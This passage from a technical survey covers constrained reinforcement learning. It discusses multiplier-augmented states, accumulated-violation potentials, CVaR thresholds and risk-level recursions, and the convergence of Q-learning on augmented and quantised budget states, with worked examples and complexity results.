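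Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues (2025) shorten the initial period of violation by training a second network to predict a good starting multiplier (*Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression*). They also prove that the values d(λ_k) regularly return close to the minimum and that large departures between these returns are exponentially unlikely. Their problem is simpler than an MDP because the transmitters' choices do not affect later channel conditions.

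### When the policy is only approximately optimal

A neural network will not meet the third assumption exactly. Suppose that its policy at every multiplier comes within ε of the maximum of the Lagrangian. Then

(λ_k − λ∗)(B − J_c(π_k)) ≥ d(λ_k) − P∗ − ε

where π_k is the policy followed at λ_k. The multiplier still drifts back once d(λ_k) exceeds P∗ by more than ε + ηM²/2. Long-run feasibility therefore survives, and the reward guarantee weakens by ε. If the network tends to overspend, the price rises until it compensates.

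This argument needs the same ε at every multiplier the agent may encounter, including large ones, where a small error in cost becomes a large error in the Lagrangian. If λ leaves the range used in training, the network may stop responding to it, and λ can then keep rising. Uslu and colleagues therefore train on multipliers drawn from simulated executions rather than uniformly from a fixed range. Their guarantee, like the one in *A State-Augmented Approach for Learning Optimal Resource Management Decisions in Wireless Networks* (2022), assumes that the network can approximate the exact maximisers closely enough, but training may not find such an approximation.

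*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) extends the method to buildings that share an electricity grid. Each building keeps its own multiplier and averages it with its neighbours' multipliers. The bound on total violation includes the policy error ε once for each building, because it is derived by comparing the learned policies with exact ones, without relying on the multipliers to correct violations.

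That bound also assumes that the average cost of the exact policy changes smoothly with λ. With finitely many states and actions, this cost is constant between critical values of λ and jumps at them, as it does at λ = 1 in the monitoring example. The bound therefore does not cover finite problems in which changing λ changes the average cost. The experiments show how hard it is to choose fixed multipliers. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained policies for 414 pairs of fixed multipliers, and only 7 pairs kept grid use within its limit without letting postponed demand pile up.

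### Recovering a single policy

The theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues applies to the trajectory generated while the agent updates λ. It does not guarantee that the policies π(s, λ_k) converge, and they may keep switching forever. If the agent stops updating λ, the guarantee no longer holds. A mixture of all past policies is near-optimal on average, but it requires storing them, and a policy drawn from it may violate the constraint badly.

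Other methods do converge to one policy. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a quadratic term to the Lagrangian that penalises deviations from the limit when the multiplier is positive. In the monitoring example with both multipliers at 1, this term breaks the tie in favour of policies that spend exactly a third of their time in each location. The penalty depends on the policy's expected cost, so the reward used to improve the policy changes whenever the policy does, and convergence theorems for a fixed reward do not apply directly. For discounted problems with a table of states and actions, Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within ε of the optimum in reward and constraint satisfaction after on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations.

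*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives two modified primal-dual methods whose final policies approach an optimal one, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' claim that dual methods do not generally converge to optimal policies applies to the classical versions. Proofs in which the actor, critic and multiplier learn at different speeds raise separate issues, as does the instability of changing multipliers in deep learning.

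### Accumulated violation instead of a price

Yu and colleagues consider an agent that must learn the transition probabilities during a single run of T steps without resets. Regret is the reward that an optimal stationary policy would earn on average over T steps, minus the reward the agent collects. Violation is the agent's total cost minus its total allowance, so staying under the allowance later can offset exceeding it earlier.

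They add this running violation, here called v, to the state. It starts at 0 and changes by

v′ = v + c(s, a) − B

before rounding to a grid. Apart from the rounding, v is the negative of a remaining budget that receives a fresh allowance of B at every step. The reshaped reward is

r̃(s, v, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(v) − Φ(v′)

where the potential Φ is zero for negative v and increases for positive v. The agent pays when its violation grows and gets a refund when it shrinks. Sauté's penalty offers no refund, which suits a limit that must hold on every trajectory but not a long-run average.

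Over the whole run, each Φ(v′) cancels against the Φ(v) of the following step. Since Φ(0) = 0, this telescoping leaves

Σ r̃ = Σ r − Φ(final v)

The total penalty thus depends only on the violation at the end of the run. A temporary violation adds no penalty if the agent makes up for it by then.

### The Huber potential

Yu and colleagues use a Huber potential, which is quadratic for small violations and linear for large ones:

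Φ(v) = 0 if v ≤ 0
Φ(v) = Λv²/(2W) if 0 < v ≤ W
Φ(v) = Λ(v − W/2) if v > W

They set W = √T and Λ = 2/κ, where κ is the margin in the Slater condition. If T = 10,000 and κ = 0.1, then W = 100 and Λ = 20. At a violation of 50, one more unit of violation lowers the reshaped reward by about 10, and at any violation above 100 it lowers the reward by 20. If the quadratic part continued past W, one more unit at a violation of 5,000 would lower the reward by about 1,000. The Huber potential's slope never exceeds Λ, so the reshaped reward stays bounded however large the violation becomes, as standard learning proofs require.

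The slope of Φ acts as a multiplier on the constraint. For v between 0 and W, it equals Λv/W, the value that the primal-dual update would produce with one-step epochs, η = Λ/W and no truncation. The two augmented states therefore carry nearly the same information, though v also records accumulated slack, which the multiplier does not retain once it reaches zero.

A primal-dual learner plans with the reward r − λ_k(c − B), which changes with every update of λ_k, so its value functions change even when its estimates of the transition probabilities do not. Yu and colleagues' agent instead plans with r̃, a fixed function of (s, v, a), and accounts for how its actions will change v.

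An earlier primal-dual algorithm by Yu, Lee and Beomhan Baek shows how much the changing reward can increase the error. It updates λ once per episode of H steps, during which the excess cost can reach H. With K = T/H episodes, the standard analysis gives an error of order 1/η + ηKH², which is √(HT) for the best η. Planning only H steps ahead adds an error of order T/H. The two errors balance at H = T^(1/3), which gives a bound of order T^(2/3). With v in the state, the first error disappears, and H = √T gives a bound of order √T. For a million steps, this reduces the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring other factors.

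### How the √T bounds arise

The algorithm divides the run into √T episodes of √T steps and carries both s and v from one episode to the next. Before each episode, it runs value iteration backwards over the episode's steps, using estimated transition probabilities and a bonus for rarely tried actions. This does not require a contraction because the horizon is finite. For each v, the algorithm caps how much the estimated values differ between the original states. Without the cap, these differences could grow with the length of the episode and weaken the bound.

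The analysis first shows that regret plus Φ(final v) is at most of order √T. Since Φ is never negative, regret has the same bound. Yu and colleagues then use strong duality to bound the violation. An agent can beat the constrained optimum only by violating the constraint, and it gains at most about λ∗ in reward per unit of violation, where λ∗ ≤ 1/κ. Beyond W, each further unit of violation adds Λ = 2/κ to Φ, at least twice that gain. A violation much larger than √T would therefore contradict the first bound.

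The grid for v runs from −2T to 2T with spacing Δ = 1/√T. Rounding shifts v by at most Δ/2 per step, or √T/2 over the whole run, which is at most the same order as the bounds. Without discounting, these errors add up but do not multiply as they did in the rescaled budget. The grid has about 4T^(3/2) points, or about 23 million for T = 32,000. Planning takes on the order of S²A operations per grid point per step, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, so the running time for all T steps is of order S²AT^(5/2).

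### Assumptions and experiment

The bounds hold with high probability for finite state and action sets. The reward and cost functions must be known and deterministic, and the agent must know the Slater margin κ, though not a policy that achieves it. Some optimal stationary policy must have an average reward and cost that do not depend on the starting state. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy.

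The algorithm also requires as input how strongly the starting state affects the total reward and cost of that optimal policy. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities would rarely have these numbers. The bounds contain a factor of S²A. With 8 states and 2 actions, S²A√T exceeds T until T reaches 16,384, even without the remaining constants, so the regret bound is uninformative for shorter runs.

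Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a chain of this size, averaging 10 runs of 32,000 steps. Its regret and violation grew more slowly than linearly and stayed below those of the earlier primal-dual algorithm. Violation grew linearly for two other methods, one of which earned more reward than the constrained optimum by exceeding the constraint limit. The tested version used a smaller bonus and a different cap than the theorem and took inputs computed by solving the true model, so the experiment supports the approach more than the exact guarantee.

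With linear function approximation, where transition probabilities, rewards and costs are linear in known features, the same analysis gives a bound of only order T^(2/3). The estimated value at one v depends on separate regressions for every violation level the agent can reach in one step, up to 2/Δ of them. A finer grid therefore enlarges the class of functions for which the proof must bound the estimation error, and this adds a term of order √(T/Δ). The rounding error is of order ΔT, so it grows as the grid gets coarser. Setting Δ = T^(−1/3) balances the two terms and matches the earlier primal-dual bound. It remains open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √T for these problems.

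## Constraints on tail risk: which extra state variable is enough

For the same budget, a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) is stricter than a limit on average cost but looser than an almost-sure limit.

### The average of the worst outcomes

For a fraction α between 0 and 1, CVaR_α(C) is the mean of the total cost C over the worst fraction α of trajectories. Suppose C is 0 on 70% of trajectories, 4 on 20% and 10 on 10%. The worst 20% are all the trajectories that cost 10 and half of those that cost 4, so CVaR_0.2(C) = 7. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, here 1.8. As α tends to zero, CVaR tends to the highest possible cost, here 10, and a limit on CVaR becomes an almost-sure constraint. Sootla and colleagues tried replacing the almost-sure constraint with a limit on CVaR_0.01. This was fairly competitive with Sauté on two navigation tasks but failed on the Reacher task.

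CVaR is also the solution of a minimisation problem over a threshold ν:

CVaR_α(C) = min_ν [ ν + (1/α) E max(C − ν, 0) ]

In the example, the thresholds 0, 4 and 10 give 9, 7 and 10. Raising ν by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by P(C > ν)/α times as much. Raising ν therefore lowers the sum as long as more than a fraction α of trajectories have a cost above ν. The best threshold in the example is 4, the cost at the edge of the worst 20%.

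For a return R, the worst outcomes are the lowest, so the formula becomes CVaR_α(R) = max_ν [ ν − (1/α) E max(ν − R, 0) ].

### Tracking the distance to a threshold

Suppose the agent only wants to make CVaR_α(C) as small as possible. It then minimises over both the policy and the threshold, and two minimisations can trade places:

min_π CVaR_α(C) = min_ν [ ν + (1/α) min_π E max(C − ν, 0) ]

For a fixed ν, the inner problem is to minimise an ordinary expectation. Its only complication is that max(C − ν, 0) depends on the total cost. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott dealt with this in 2011 by adding the accumulated cost to the state. One can equally track the distance x to the threshold, which starts at ν and falls by c(s, a) at every step. For an undiscounted episode of H steps, the Bellman equation is

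V_h(s, x) = min_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′, x − c(s, a)),  V_{H+1}(s, x) = max(−x, 0)

The variable x is a remaining budget much like Sauté's z, but it starts at ν instead of B, and the agent is penalized only once, at the end, in proportion to the overshoot. With discounted costs, the update is (x − c)/γ_c, as in Sauté, and multiplying the final overshoot by γ_c^H converts it back to the original units.

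*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with returns, where x is the reward the agent still needs to reach the threshold. The agent first receives 1 or 0 with equal probability. It then chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1.5 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.25, always gambling and never gambling both have a CVaR of 0.5. The best policy is to gamble only after a first reward of 0, which has a CVaR of 0.75.

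The best threshold here is 1.5. After a first reward of 1, x is 0.5, and the certain reward covers it exactly. After a first reward of 0, x is 1.5, and the gamble leaves an expected shortfall of 0.375, compared with 1 for the certain reward. The average shortfall is then 0.1875, which gives an objective value of 1.5 − 4 · 0.1875 = 0.75.

The agent does not know the best ν in advance, so it needs an outer search over this single number. Since ν is only the starting value of x, one backward pass gives the inner value for every ν. Wang and colleagues search a grid because the function is not convex in ν and a local search could stop at the wrong threshold. Rounding rewards to a grid with spacing ι changes the result by at most Hι.

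### Tracking a risk level

The distance x is continuous, and its range grows with the length of the problem. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed instead tracking a risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1.

Their method uses a second formula for CVaR. Imagine an opponent who wants to lower the expected return and may multiply the probability of any trajectory by up to 1/α, provided that the probabilities still sum to one. The opponent does best to put all the probability on the worst fraction α, so the resulting expectation is CVaR_α(R). The opponent can also proceed step by step, giving each next state s′ a new probability ζ(s′) of at most P(s′)/α:

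CVaR_α(R) = min_ζ Σ_s′ ζ(s′) CVaR_α(s′)(R | s′),  α(s′) = α ζ(s′)/P(s′)

The new risk level α(s′) is the fraction of trajectories through s′ that belong to the worst fraction α of all trajectories. This formula is correct for a policy that depends only on the history of states and actions. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues moved the maximisation over actions inside the sum, so that the agent optimises separately for each next state and risk level.

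Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this step can fail. In their counterexample, the process starts in state A or B with equal probability, and α = 0.5. State B pays 10. In A, the agent can choose Safe, which pays 0, or Gamble, which pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The table shows the expected return for three of the opponent's possible choices:

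| Opponent's probability of A | Gamble | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

The agent must choose a single action for A, and that action determines the worst half of the outcomes. The CVaR of each action is the lowest value in its column, −14 for Gamble and 0 for Safe, so the best achievable CVaR is 0. The recursion instead lets the agent pick the better action in each row, after the opponent has moved. This gives 6, 4 and 40. The lowest value the opponent can force is 4, even with the choices that the table omits, but no policy has a CVaR of 4. A finer grid cannot remove this error because the calculation already treats the risk level as continuous.

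The recursion can also select the wrong policy. In a second example, again with α = 0.5 and two equally likely states, state B gives a reward of 200. In state A, the agent can take a guaranteed 0, a gamble between −100 and 400 with equal odds, or a third action with a larger possible reward. The recursion computes a value of 100 and selects the guaranteed 0. That policy has a CVaR of 0, while choosing the gamble would give a CVaR of 50. Hau and colleagues show that increasing the third action's largest reward can make the loss arbitrarily large, and that such failures can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1. Several papers had already built on the 2015 method, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles.

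A similar recursion does work for value at risk, the highest return that the agent falls short of with probability at most α. A lower limit on value at risk is a chance constraint. The agent, rather than an opponent, divides the permitted failure probability among the next states, much as it divided an expected budget in the methods for expectation constraints. In the first counterexample with α = 0.2, the agent can assign all of this probability to A. Gamble may then fail in 40% of visits to A, which is exactly how often it returns −50, so the agent secures a return of 10 with probability 0.8. Safe would secure only 0. The agent maximises over both the division and the actions, so the order of these two choices does not matter.

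A Bellman recursion on an augmented state is therefore valid only if the order it imposes on the choices gives the same answer as the original problem. The distance x meets this condition because it depends only on what has already happened. The CVaR risk level does not, because it depends on an opponent's choice and the recursion lets the agent respond to that choice.

### When the computed value is correct

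Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, examine the CVaR evaluation gap, which is the difference between the value that the recursion assigns to a policy and the policy's true CVaR. They consider finite problems with a fixed horizon and deterministic policies that choose an action from the state and the risk level. The gap is never negative, because an opponent who must work through risk levels step by step has no more options than one who reweights whole trajectories.

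They prove that the gap is zero exactly when some worst-case reweighting of trajectories corresponds to a consistent sequence of risk levels. At each of these levels, the policy must choose the action it takes on the actual trajectory. In the second example, the recursion's policy takes the certain 0 in A at risk levels up to 0.5 and the third action above that. The recursion leaves the level at 0.5 in both states and averages 0 and 200 to get 100. But the worst half of the outcomes consists entirely of visits to A, which corresponds to a risk level of 1 in A. At that level the policy would take the third action, so no consistent sequence exists, and the gap is 100.

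A policy that ignores the risk level has no gap between its computed and true values, and some policies that use the risk level have none either. For example, a policy that gambles in A at levels of 0.5 and above, and otherwise takes the certain 0, has a computed value of 50, which is also its true value and the highest true value possible. The recursion instead selects a policy with a computed value of 100 but a true value of at most 50. Maximising the computed value therefore favours policies whose values the recursion overestimates.

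Godbout and Durand also show that correct evaluation would still not produce a single policy that is optimal for all risk levels. In the same example, the best action in A is the certain 0 when the initial α is 0.25, the gamble when it is 0.5, and the third action when it is 0.75. The risk level on reaching A is 0.5 in all three cases, so a policy that depends only on the state and the current risk level cannot choose correctly in all of them. They recommend training a separate policy for each target risk level.

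An exact solution on (s, x) is not tied to one initial level α, although threshold methods have been described that way. The inner problem minimises the expected overshoot or shortfall and does not involve α, so a single policy on (s, x) works for every α. The level determines only the starting threshold. In the example, the best threshold is 0 for α = 0.25 and 200 for α = 0.5, so the agent arrives in A with different values of x and can act differently.

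Two of their questions remain open. One is whether every history-dependent policy has an equivalent on the risk-level state without a gap. The other is whether a gap can be detected without first calculating the worst-case reweighting of whole trajectories. Answers would be useful because the same bounded grid works for risk levels in every problem, unlike for accumulated costs.

### Limiting CVaR instead of optimising it

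With a safety constraint, the agent instead maximises its expected return subject to CVaR_α(C) ≤ B. Sootla and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that Bäuerle and Ott's result covers only the unconstrained problem. They thought it might still be open whether a Bellman equation holds for the constrained problem and what form its optimal policy takes. Chow and colleagues' 2017 actor-critic algorithm for this constraint nevertheless uses the state (s, x).

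The threshold formula settles part of the question for finite problems. A policy satisfies the constraint exactly when some ν satisfies

E max(C − ν, 0) ≤ α(B − ν)

For a fixed ν, this is an expectation constraint on a cost incurred at the end of the episode. If the horizon is fixed and costs take finitely many values, the occupancy-measure argument applies at each step, so randomised policies that use s, x and the time do as well as policies with full memory. The state (s, x) is therefore large enough, but the agent may need to randomise, which it never needs to do when it only optimises CVaR.

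Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 10 with probability 0.1, and the other gives no reward and incurs no cost. With α = 0.1 and a CVaR limit of B = 5, always taking the first action breaks the limit because its CVaR is 10. Taking it half the time has a CVaR of 5 and earns 0.5 on average, the most possible within the limit. With ν = 0 and a Lagrange multiplier of 1 on the expected overshoot, the problem has an ordinary Bellman equation. But both actions then have a value of 0, the same kind of tie that arises with multipliers for average costs. An equation that enforces the limit directly would need a second extra variable, the expected overshoot that the agent may still incur.

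### A reduction to standard algorithms

The threshold method extends beyond CVaR to a family of risk measures called optimised certainty equivalents:

OCE_u(R) = max_b [ b + E u(R − b) ]

*Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) lists the usual conditions on the utility function u: it is concave and never decreases, u(0) = 0, and its slope at zero is 1 (or, if there is a kink, 1 lies between the slopes on either side). Choosing u(t) = min(t/α, 0) gives CVaR, a quadratic u gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and an exponential u gives entropic risk. Entropic risk needs no extra variable. The exponential of a sum is a product, so past rewards only rescale the value of every future choice by the same factor.

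For the other measures, Wang and colleagues add b to the state and subtract each reward from b. The agent receives nothing until the last step, when it receives u(r − b), where r is the original reward for that step. They prove that, for some starting value of b, an optimal policy for this ordinary problem also maximises the risk measure. They assume a fixed horizon and a total return between 0 and 1.

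The first result on learning guarantees covers algorithms that explore by acting on optimistic value estimates. If such an algorithm has a regret bound on the augmented problem, its regret for the risk measure is at most that bound multiplied by the largest absolute value of u on [−1, 1], plus any error in the optimism. For CVaR the factor is 1/α, or 20 at α = 0.05.

Whether the regret bound holds on the augmented problem depends on the algorithm. A model-based algorithm only has to estimate the original transition probabilities, as with the remaining budget. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, Wang and colleagues obtain a CVaR regret of order (1/α)√(SAHK), up to logarithmic factors. For a model-free algorithm that learns values, they also assume that the total return takes finitely many values and that the class of candidate value functions is closed under the augmented Bellman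 operator.

Policy-gradient methods need finitely many possible returns for another reason. They do not explore systematically, so Wang and colleagues start training from thresholds drawn uniformly from the m possible returns. The error at the threshold that matters can be up to m times the average error, so the bound grows by a factor of m. With 100 possible returns and α = 0.05, the total factor, m/α, is 2,000. Under these conditions, natural policy gradient, which rescales each gradient step to suit the policy, converges to the best CVaR if it has a table of policy parameters and exact action values.

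Wang and colleagues tested both approaches on their two-step example, where the best CVaR is 0.75 and policies that ignore b reach at most 0.5. Over ten runs, the optimistic algorithm averaged 0.75 and the policy-gradient algorithm 0.71. Neural-network versions first levelled off after about 2,000 steps at a policy that ignored b, then reached the optimum after about 8,000.

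## Q-learning and value iteration on the augmented state space

If there are finitely many states, actions and reachable budgets, the augmented problem is an ordinary finite MDP, and value iteration and Q-learning converge on it by their usual proofs. The number of reachable budgets is finite, for example, when costs are whole numbers, γ_c = 1 and all negative budgets are merged into one overspent level. A budget of B units then has B + 2 levels, so the table has B + 2 times as many entries as the original.

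The Q-learning update on the augmented state is

Q(s, z, a) ← Q(s, z, a) + α [ r_n(s, z, a) + γ max_b Q(s′, z′, b) − Q(s, z, a) ],  z′ = z − c(s, a)

Most of the convergence conditions carry over. The table is finite, a finite penalty n keeps the reward bounded, and the next augmented state depends only on (s, z, a), under a rule that does not change over time. The step sizes satisfy their conditions if the agent sets them according to how many times it has visited each triple (s, z, a).

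The remaining condition is that the agent visits every triple infinitely often. This is impossible in a single endless run if the budget can only fall, because the agent cannot return to a level after leaving it. Resets solve the problem in principle, if the update at the end of an episode uses only the final reward and not the value of the next starting state. But the agent may still reach low budgets very rarely. In the Left/Right example, an agent that explores by choosing each action half the time overspends in one episode out of eight with a budget of 2, but in only about one in two million with a budget of 20. The penalty does not affect the table until the agent first overspends.

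The designer can avoid this by starting episodes at random budgets. The budget is only a number that the wrapper keeps, so changing it does not require changing the environment.

### Training every budget level from one transition

Brahmanage and Kumar relabel recorded transitions with random budgets. With a table, the agent can use every budget instead. After each transition, it computes the reshaped reward and next budget for every budget z in the table, then updates Q(s, z, a) as if its budget had been z. In the Left/Right example with a budget of 2, playing Left once updates four entries, including the one for the overspent state.

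The visiting condition then requires only that the agent try every original pair (s, a) infinitely often, as in ordinary Q-learning. Resets are necessary only if the original problem already needed them. The updates at different levels share the same random next state, so their errors are correlated. The proof still holds because it requires each entry's error to average to zero given the past, but does not require errors in different entries to be independent.

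The method fails if the budget affects the environment. A vehicle with less fuel is lighter and may accelerate faster, so a transition recorded with a full tank would be wrong for a nearly empty one. The method also fails if the environment ends the episode when the agent overspends, because the agent never sees what would have happened next.

### Listing the reachable costs

McMahan and Zhu construct a finite augmented state space for problems with H steps, in which costs may be random or negative. Each augmented state is a pair (s, C), where s is the original state and C is the accumulated cost, which equals B − z when γ_c = 1. They find the pairs that can occur by working forwards from the starting state with C = 0. From each pair, they consider every action whose possible costs all keep the total within B, and add each pair (s′, C + c) that can follow.

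This test checks only one step ahead, so the list can include dead ends. If the budget is 2 and the agent has already used 1, an action with a cost of 1 passes the test, but it may lead to a state where every action costs 1. Planning backwards from the last step assigns a value of minus infinity to such a state and to every action that might lead to it. If every state has an action with no cost, there are no dead ends, and the list contains exactly the pairs that feasible policies can reach.

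The equivalence theorem shows that nothing else about the past matters. If any history reaches a listed pair at step h without exceeding the budget, the best value the agent can still achieve within the budget equals the pair's optimal value in the augmented problem. The optimal augmented policy therefore solves the original constrained problem. If the starting pair has a value of minus infinity, no feasible policy exists.

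The contraction proof does not allow values of minus infinity, but Q-learning can handle them here. An entry becomes minus infinity only when the agent has seen that the action can lead to a real dead end, and the entry then keeps that value. Once the agent has found all such entries, which takes finitely many visits, the remaining problem has bounded values.

A learner must still know which costs are possible, or it can discover that an action is unsafe only by exceeding the budget. McMahan and Zhu leave open how to learn a feasible policy without ever violating the constraint during training.

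### Cost diversity

The size of the augmented problem depends on its cost diversity D, the largest number of different accumulated costs that can occur at any one step. With S states, A actions and at most m possible costs per action, planning takes on the order of HS²AmD operations, and storing the policy takes on the order of HSD entries. To find a policy within ε of the optimum with probability 1 − δ, a learning algorithm needs on the order of

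H³SAD log(1/δ)/ε²

samples, up to logarithmic factors.

The sample bound includes the factor D because it treats the augmented problem as entirely unknown. A model-based learner that uses each observation at every cost level should be able to avoid most of this factor, although planning time still grows with D.

The cost diversity depends mainly on how precisely the costs are specified. If each cost has at most k bits, including the sign, and there are d constraints, then

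D ≤ H^d · 2^((k+1)d)

For 100 steps and one constraint, the bound is 51,200 with 8-bit costs and about 13 million with 16-bit costs. A second constraint squares these numbers. With a fixed number of constraints, the method runs in polynomial time if k grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size.

### Why the exact problem is hard

When costs have many digits, D can grow exponentially with H, and McMahan and Zhu show that no method can avoid this difficulty in general unless P = NP. They encode the knapsack problem in a process with one state and two actions. At each step, the agent either leaves an item or takes it, receiving its value as reward and its weight as cost. The best policy within the budget selects the most valuable set of items that fits in the knapsack. This process has no randomness, so the difficulty comes from dividing the budget over time, whereas in the methods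 for expected costs the knapsack problem arose from dividing the budget among possible next states.

With two constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. This follows from the partition problem, another standard NP-hard problem, in which a list of whole numbers must be split into two parts with equal sums. Each step corresponds to one number in the list. The first action adds that number to the first cost, the second action adds it to the second cost, and each budget is half the sum of the list. A policy therefore meets both constraints only if it splits the list into two parts with equal sums. Accepting a lower reward does not help, because an algorithm that found any feasible policy would solve the partition problem.

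These results are consistent with the convergence of Q-learning, because the convergence theorem puts no limit on the size of the table or the time required.

### Rounding the accumulated cost

An approximation can instead allow a small violation of the budget. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of a unit ℓ before adding it to the tracked total. After h steps, the tracked total is below the true total by at most hℓ. Every policy that stays within the budget under the true costs also does so under the rounded costs, so the best policy for the rounded problem achieves at least as much reward as the best feasible policy for the original problem. The true cost of the rounded problem's best policy may exceed the budget by up to Hℓ, so setting ℓ = ε/H limits the excess to ε.

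For example, with a budget of 1, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the unit is 0.01. A cost of 0.109 is rounded down to 0.10, so the agent may take an action with that cost ten times, for a true total of 1.09. If costs are never negative, the tracked total has only 101 possible values. If they can be negative, McMahan and Zhu also set a lower limit on the tracked total, because an agent whose total is low enough can no longer exceed the budget in the remaining steps.

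With one constraint, the running time grows with H⁵/ε², or with H³/ε² if costs are never negative. The largest possible cost must also be of moderate size.

To rule out any violation, the designer can run the same algorithm with a budget of B − ε. The true cost then stays within B, but the policy is only guaranteed to earn at least as much reward as the best policy for a budget of B − ε, which can be far less than the best for B. For example, if the only rewarding action costs exactly B, any reduction in the budget makes it unavailable, and the value drops to zero. This discontinuity also causes problems for Q-learning with continuous budgets.

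McMahan and Zhu timed both methods on knapsack problems with random rewards and costs between 0 and 1. The exact method took about a minute with 15 steps. Almost every subset of steps has a different total cost, so the number of totals approaches 2¹⁵, or 32,768. With 100 steps, the approximation took about 2 seconds when it could exceed the budget by up to 10%, and at most 0.0008 seconds when it could exceed it by up to 100%.

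These timings show how the method scales but not how good its policies are. The budget was 15 for the exact method and 100 for the approximation, and no policy could exceed it in that many steps. In the fastest runs, the rounding unit was at least 1, so every cost below 1 counted as zero and the agent in effect ignored costs. A more informative comparison used budgets of 0.1 and 10 and up to 50 steps. In that comparison, the approximation and the reduced-budget version earned similar rewards even in the worst of ten trials. The optimal value lies between the two, so both were close to optimal.

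Discounted costs can produce infinitely many accumulated totals, so the exact construction no longer gives a finite table. McMahan and Zhu instead truncate the problem at the step after which the remaining discounted costs cannot exceed ε, then apply the rounding to the truncated problem. With γ_c = 0.99, costs of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the truncated problem has about 690 steps.

### What quantised Q-learning converges to

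Another way to handle a continuous budget is to track its exact value and divide its range into bins. In the quantised Q-learning of Kara and colleagues, the agent observes the exact state and reward but looks up and updates the table entry for the bin containing that state. The bins can cover the whole augmented state x = (s, z), so the original state s may be continuous too.

The sequence of bins is not Markov. Suppose budget bins have a width of 1 and each step reduces the budget by 0.4. An agent that starts with 2.9 stays in the bin from 2 to 3 for two steps, at 2.5 and 2.1, and leaves it on the third. The bin alone does not determine when the agent leaves. Kara and colleagues therefore use a convergence theorem for partial observations. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) extends this approach to other non-Markovian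 processes whose long-run averages converge.

The table converges with probability one to the solution of

Q∗(y, a) = r̄(y, a) + γ Σ_y′ P̄(y′ | y, a) max_b Q∗(y′, b)

where y and y′ are bins. This is the Bellman equation of a finite MDP. Its reward r̄ and transition probabilities P̄ are averages of the true ones over the points in each bin, weighted by how often the exploration policy visits those points in the long run. Two exploration policies can therefore lead to different limits, even if both try every action in every bin infinitely often.

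The theorem requires step sizes based on the number of visits to each bin-action pair. Under the exploration policy, the true state must have a unique long-run distribution, and the agent must visit every bin-action pair infinitely often. The reward must be bounded, but the theorem does not require continuity, which matters only for assessing how good the resulting policy is in the original problem.

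### How close the limit is to the optimum

Kara and colleagues give three results, which use different measures of how smoothly the next state's distribution changes with the current state. Total variation compares the probabilities that two distributions give to every event. Wasserstein distance is the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A quantity is Lipschitz with constant L if its change between two states is at most L times the distance between them. Below, L_r is this constant for the reward, L_P is the constant for the transitions, and Δ is the largest bin diameter.

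| Transitions | Other conditions | Loss from following the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly continuous | Continuous, bounded reward | Tends to 0 as the bins shrink, with no stated rate |
| Lipschitz in total variation | Lipschitz, bounded reward | At most 2(L_r + γL_P r_max/(1 − γ)) times the discounted sum of expected distances within bins |
| Lipschitz in Wasserstein distance | Lipschitz reward, compact state set | At most 2L_rΔ/((1 − γ)²(1 − γL_P)) |

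The first result assigns everything outside a growing bounded region to a single bin. The second lets the designer use small bins where the agent spends most of its time and large ones elsewhere, while the third depends only on the largest bin.

A remaining budget does not satisfy the second condition when costs are deterministic. If two budgets differ by even a tiny amount, the same state and action lead with certainty to two different next budgets, so the two distributions are as far apart in total variation as possible. This is true however smooth the rest of the environment is.

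*Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning* (Biçer, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) refines the second result for unbounded states but keeps its total-variation condition. It also requires large states to shrink towards the origin on average, whereas a budget rescaled by γ_c < 1 grows whenever the agent incurs no cost. Capping the budget, as described for Sauté, bounds its range but does not change the total-variation distance.

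A deterministic budget can satisfy the third condition, but the bound is then weak. Because the budget update magnifies differences, L_P is at least 1/γ_c. The bound holds only if γL_P < 1, which requires γ < γ_c. With γ_c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the smallest possible L_P is 1, and the bound is two million times L_rΔ.

### The jump at zero

All three results also require a continuous reward, but the reshaped reward jumps from r(s, a) to −n when z falls below zero. Sauté's Bellman equation still holds with this jump, but the near-optimality results for quantised Q-learning do not apply, so quantised Q-learning is only guaranteed to converge to the solution of the averaged problem.

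Suppose a bin contains the budgets from −0.05 to 0.05, the ordinary reward is 1 and the penalty is 100. The average reward in this bin is −49.5 if half of the visits occur after overspending, but −0.01 if only 1% do. How strictly the learned policy enforces the limit therefore depends on how the agent explored.

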